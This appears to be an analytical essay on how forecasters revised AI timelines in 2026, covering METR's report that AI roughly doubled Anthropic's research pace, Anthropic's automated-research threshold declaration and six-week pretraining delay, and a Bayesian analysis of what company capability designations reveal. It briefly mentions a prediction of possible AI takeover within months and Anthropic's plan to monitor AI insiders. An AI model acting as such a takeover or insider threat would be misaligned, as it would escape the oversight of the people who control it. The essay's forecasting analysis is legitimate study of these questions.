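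Withheld models can explain only part of the difference between METR's finding and Epoch's index, which showed no change of pace. If a company that used to release its models without delay doubled its internal pace of progress, its release delay would have to grow to six months over a year for its public models to show no speed-up. Anthropic held Mythos back for only four months. The rest of the difference could come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, from differences between the two indices, or from a true speed-up smaller than a factor of 1.9.

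The acceleration that Epoch AI found in public data dates from April 2024, about a year and a half before the break in Anthropic's scores.

The trend in released models, with their safeguards in place, is better for forecasting when the public, including malicious users, will be able to use a given ability. For forecasting when AI will speed up AI research, the trend in internal models is better because researchers use those models first.

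### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of the models themselves so that risk prevention can keep up. Holding back releases does little to address this problem. Amodei repeated the argument on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

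Amodei's new essay included a delay to pretraining among several measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training. In it, Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

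This delay slows progress, and the timing suggests that the automated-research designation did not cause it. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the listing document it filed on 26 October. That was 15 days before it declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. When it decided on the delay, Anthropic may have expected to meet the threshold, but the reasons Amodei gave were the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

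Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains. This hides progress, since the models already exist. News reports did not always distinguish the release hold from the six-week training delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers both, but its headline mentions only the release hold. The online summary of Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* describes a six-week delay to a model's release, although the six weeks apply to training.

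Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable until two weeks after its training ends. Safety work can start as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished roughly five or six weeks apart, so at that pace the wait would take up more than a third of the time before the next model arrives. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.

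Amodei wants a law that would delay much more capable models by 60 to 90 days. If such a law covered every new model, and models kept arriving at that speed, researchers would usually be working with a model one or two generations old.

### What a six-week delay does to the trend

A six-week delay across the whole frontier would have a small effect on public measurements. Six weeks is 42 days, or 0.38 of a 110-day doubling time, so the frontier time horizon on any later date would be about 23% shorter. Epoch's index would be about 1.7 points lower. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of a single model's score, so nobody could confirm the pause from the public trends.

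The actual effect could be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and may start the January run with better methods. It could also be larger. Johnson quotes Amodei warning that the company may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." According to Business Today, Anthropic has moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100. In Cotra's model of research, which gives labour and computing power equal weight, moving a tenth of a company's researchers to other work would cut its rate of discovery by about 5%. Unlike the six weeks, that loss would last as long as the staff stayed in their new jobs.

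Outsiders also dispute whether the pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. The dates are consistent with this, since Model 4 finished in September or October. Another commenter replies that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk. The claim that nobody else can audit the calendar may be too strong, since the METR employees now working inside Anthropic might notice a large training run. They would find it harder to establish when Anthropic would have started without the delay.

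The two decisions should also affect the public data at different times. The release hold can flatten the public series immediately, while the training delay will appear only when the postponed model would have come out, some months after January. If few new Claude scores appear in December, the release hold is the likely cause, and forecasters should not move any date later because of it.

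## What forecasters used, and what a designation adds

Many forecasters who revised their dates in 2026 explained why, and almost none of them mentioned a designation. They cited time horizons, index scores, surveys of AI companies' staff, revenue and, from November, METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project, a different group from the blog Forecasting AI Futures, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its members regularly publish forecasts of when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

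In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their reasons were METR's new task suite, results for new models, a shorter doubling time, and how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. They did not list OpenAI's decision eight weeks earlier to treat a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

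The two still disagreed by about 17 months, almost entirely because of two assumptions about METR's trend. Lifland explained them to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo assumed that the time horizon doubled every 4 months, while Lifland assumed 4.5. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's model moved the Automated Coder milestone from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thought that a much shorter time horizon would be enough for the milestone. Using Lifland's requirement as well moved the date to December 2029, almost the same as Lifland's own.

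The project also compares actual progress with its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's final stretch, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, their preliminary figure had risen to 75%.

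In August the project changed its main input, because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

months remaining = *d* × log₂ [(*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

where *U* is today's uplift, *V* is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and *d* is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *U*, 20 for *V* and five months for *d*. The ratio is 19, or 4.25 doublings, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

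Anthropic's staff surveys supplied much of the evidence on growth. The coding uplift staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated it, but a constant bias would distort the growth rate less than the level. The project's other two inputs were METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. OpenAI had announced about a week earlier that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra, and the project's dates became only slightly earlier.

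Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates a long way on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their "single biggest source" was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

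They then estimated the date by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

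The last method updates directly on evidence. The group ran its existing model many times with different assumptions, discarded the runs in which AI had not sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026, and took the date from the remaining runs. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because that meant the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the remaining runs.

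Every method uses measurements, staff reports or METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues mention many other factors, but no method uses a designation as an input.

### Greenblatt, Todd and the large panels

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has changed direction twice on AI timelines. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by the time GPT-5 came out, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. The time horizon METR measures was doubling every 135 days, faster than in previous years, but he had seen no very large jumps.

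Earlier that year, Anthropic had activated ASL-3 and OpenAI had classified ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. A forecaster who treated these designations as milestones on the way to advanced AI would have shortened their timeline. Greenblatt lengthened his timeline and mentioned neither designation.

He reversed course in Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex had exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 then did so again. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, and he had seen AIs complete very large software tasks whose results were easy to check. According to a summary of the post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, he raised his probability for the end of 2028 from 15% to about 30%.

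Todd ended his spring review of the evidence with five things to watch: Claude Mythos's time horizon at 80% success, the next models' scores on Epoch's index, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of uplift, and the price of computing power, which had risen 30% in four months. He took index scores from a Claude system card but did not mention threshold findings, which Anthropic also reports in its system cards. The source list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* likewise includes Epoch's index, METR's horizons and computing prices.

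The sceptics argue from measurements too. Naam bases his case against imminent superintelligence on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

Large panels are harder to interpret because a median date does not show what influenced the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median for its superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date in late July was October 2032. These dates are later than the AI Futures Project's 2027 partly because the definitions differ. The institute asks about AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do research.

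Another part may be error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

One forecast for 2027 does list a designation among its reasons. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, predicts that AI will begin improving itself autonomously that year. It reports that OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement in a system card released on 17 November. In September OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below High in that area. The post also cites remarks by Google's leaders, measurements of AI-driven acceleration and other people's forecasts. The blogger admits that he is "probably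 wrong", and the two AI models he asked for a forecast were more conservative. This is slight evidence about how forecasters reason, but the tier concerns AI research itself, so it is the kind of designation most likely to matter for timelines.

### What people reacted to in early November

Anthropic's statements about its automated-research threshold and METR's report on the same subject came out within nine days of each other, so we can see which of them changed forecasters' views.

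| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's listing document warns that the company may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | An amended version adds that this has happened before, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold |
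| 9 November | Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this model does not meet it |
| 10 November | The AI Futures Project publishes its new dates, and Anthropic declares the threshold met in a second amendment |

Cotra opens her post with the sentence from the 2 November filing, but she reached her conclusion by comparing METR's findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy. She called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, bigger than the attack on Hugging Face.

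Lifland and colleagues published on the same day as Anthropic's declaration and credited METR. Mowshowitz reviewed the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* on 18 November, when the declaration had been public for eight days, and still described them as responses to METR. The two most prominent were the AI Futures Project's update and new predictions by Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who foresaw a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report was the most influential new evidence behind the alarm.

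The comparison is not quite fair to the filings, because METR published a long report while Anthropic put a few sentences into a document for investors. Two days later, Zinner looked for a separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. A prominent statement might have provoked a stronger reaction. The first filing also came only three days before METR's report, and one of those days was the day of the American midterm elections.

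Even so, the filing of 2 November was the first public sign that Anthropic no longer stood by "not yet". It came three days before METR published, and it was news to anyone who had read only the company's August Risk Report. By 10 November there was much less left to learn. The declaration confirmed a judgment that Cotra had already made from public material, though the outcome had not been certain. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

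The number of alarmed forecasters also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They were reacting to one report, and they talk to each other. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling in her post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Readers who treat their views as separate confirmations of a short timeline are counting METR's findings several times.

How much forecasters changed their forecasts depended on what they had expected. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. thezvi made only minor changes because he had already concluded that progress was accelerating. He asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

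His complaint has some merit, since Anthropic had already published an estimate not far below METR's. METR added an outside check, evidence that the change had lasted, and a guess at AI's share of it. The AI Futures Project needed that share for its own model, which may explain why a small change in the estimate produced a large change in the project's forecast dates.

### Measuring the news in a designation

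Let *H* be the claim that advanced AI will arrive by a certain date, *T* the trend data that a forecaster has already taken into account, and *D* a designation. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(*D* | *H*, *T*) / P(*D* | not *H*, *T*)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the company would make the designation if advanced AI were near, divided by the chance that it would do so if advanced AI were not near. Both chances are conditional on *T*. Otherwise, when a designation followed a year of rising scores, the ratio would also include the evidence from those scores.

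Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 30%, the figure Greenblatt reached in 2026. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 0.51, which correspond to a probability of 0.51/1.51, or 34%.

| Designation | Chance if advanced AI is near | Chance if it is not | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company had planned it before testing the model | 98% | 96% | 1.02 | 30% |
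| It confirms what an outside report suggested | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| It concerns models that no outsider has measured | 50% | 25% | 2 | 46% |

A likelihood ratio of 2 would double a forecaster's odds, which is a large update for one announcement. When Greenblatt went from 15% to 30%, his odds rose 2.4 times, but he was responding to several surprisingly strong models, a shorter doubling time and demonstrations he had seen himself.

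If people gave an event probability *p*, learning that it happened can multiply their probability of anything else by at most 1/*p*. In April 2025, a play-money market put the chance of an ASL-3 announcement that year at 72%. A forecaster who agreed, and who thought there was a 30% chance that advanced AI was near, could have gone no higher than 42% after the announcement, even if it had been certain in every future where advanced AI was near.

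Information theory expresses the same thing in bits. An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a coin toss carries 1 bit. An announcement with a probability of 72% carries 0.47 bits. If Anthropic had made no announcement by the end of 2025, that would have carried 1.84 bits. Few people had traded on the market, so these numbers are only illustrations.

In August, Kokotajlo forecast a less than 4% chance of the speed-up that the AI Futures Project later derived from METR's report. At 4%, learning of that speed-up would provide 4.6 bits of information, about ten times as much as the ASL-3 announcement. This figure depends on one person's model and assumes that METR's estimate is right.

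Bits measure surprise, but a surprising event can still have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the question at hand. If a company unexpectedly designated a model for its knowledge of nuclear materials, forecasters of automated AI research would have little reason to change their estimates.

### What a designation can add

Companies see test results that outsiders do not. This hardly mattered for ASL-3, because Anthropic published the test scores on the same day, so the designation added little for anyone who read past the headlines. A designation adds more when the company can't publish the evidence, as with most of what METR saw at Anthropic. The 10 November determination let outsiders know how people with the full data interpreted it, though METR had already given its own interpretation of much of the same data and had less reason than Anthropic to favor a particular conclusion.

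Designations add the most when a model is unreleased. When OpenAI warned about Astra in August, outsiders had no score to plot. The warning could justify a ratio near 2 for someone forecasting AI's effect on cybersecurity, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will automate research.

Anthropic's declaration also concerned models that outsiders had not seen and, unlike a benchmark trend, included a claim about the future. Under the company's policy, as Zinner describes it, the threshold is met only if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. So if Anthropic followed this policy, it expects the pace to keep increasing. METR had only called this a significant risk.

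Todd's scoring suggests that company leaders' predictions deserve more credit than they usually get, since a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But the filing does not name the models or give the size of the acceleration or a date. A forecaster could reasonably give the declaration a ratio of about 1.2 after reading METR's report, and closer to 2 without it.

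Designations can also come with delays or restrictions that burden the company, which are harder to fake than a statement. But companies took such steps in 2026 both with and without a tier designation, so a forecaster who tracks them will capture this evidence either way.

Finally, a designation can change the pace of AI development that forecasters are trying to predict. A capability that triggers OpenAI's Critical tier suggests that advanced AI will arrive sooner, but a halt at that tier would delay it. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who wants a calendar date from it has to add the effect of a possible halt.

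Anthropic's threshold does not require a halt. Once it is met, Zinner writes, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to search those records for threats from insiders (human or AI), do more security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing the same way and concluded that the company would not slow down alone. A month later Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, for reasons Amodei did not link to the threshold.

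The effect of a delay depends on how steeply the forecast rises. Greenblatt's 2025 forecast rises from 15% at the start of 2029 to 45% at the start of 2033, or 7.5 points a year, so a six-week delay to the whole field would lower it by less than one point. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that can do all white-collar work rises from almost nothing to around 50% in under 14 months. The same delay would lower that forecast by about five points, more than the four points that a designation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 adds to a 30% forecast. For people with short timelines, what a company does after a designation may therefore matter more than the designation.

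### Why the ratio is often close to one

Most tiers concern a particular danger, so they provide little information about general ability. For example, Anthropic's flagship models stayed at the ASL-3 standard while METR's time horizon rose sevenfold. This limitation matters much less for the automated-research threshold and OpenAI's self-improvement tier, because both concern the process that forecasters of advanced AI most want to predict. For someone forecasting biological risk, the relevant tier is more useful than METR's horizon, which is only a weak proxy for that risk.

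Precaution raises the chance of a designation in both futures, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Anthropic decided on ASL-3 for its next flagship before it had finished testing the model, much like the first invented case. Saturated tests have the same effect, because a company that can no longer rule out a tier has to apply it to strong and merely good models alike.

OpenAI's two announcements about Astra show that a precautionary statement can be more surprising than the finding that follows it. The finding of 1 September was the stronger claim, but readers had known since the precautionary statement 25 days earlier that OpenAI thought it possible.

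The issuer can also rewrite the criteria for reaching a tier. Anthropic's automated-research threshold can be met in two ways. One requires a model that could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, and according to Zinner, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this model does not seem close to that. Anthropic met the threshold the other way, through the doubled pace, four months after the current wording took effect. It would not have met the standard used in its February argument, which was full automation. The change from "not yet" to "met" is therefore partly due to the change in criteria.

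This makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio very hard to estimate. A forecaster has to judge how often a company would make the same designation if advanced AI were not near, using only a handful of past designations made under definitions that have changed. For METR's time horizons, a forecaster has data on dozens of models and a published history of revisions. A company's account of its evidence is not always a good substitute for such a record, as METR (2026) found with Anthropic's February report.

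OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it kept its definition of Critical in cybersecurity while rewriting its framework. Before reading much into GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement, a forecaster would need to know whether OpenAI had judged that model by the same text it used for GPT-6 Astra in September.
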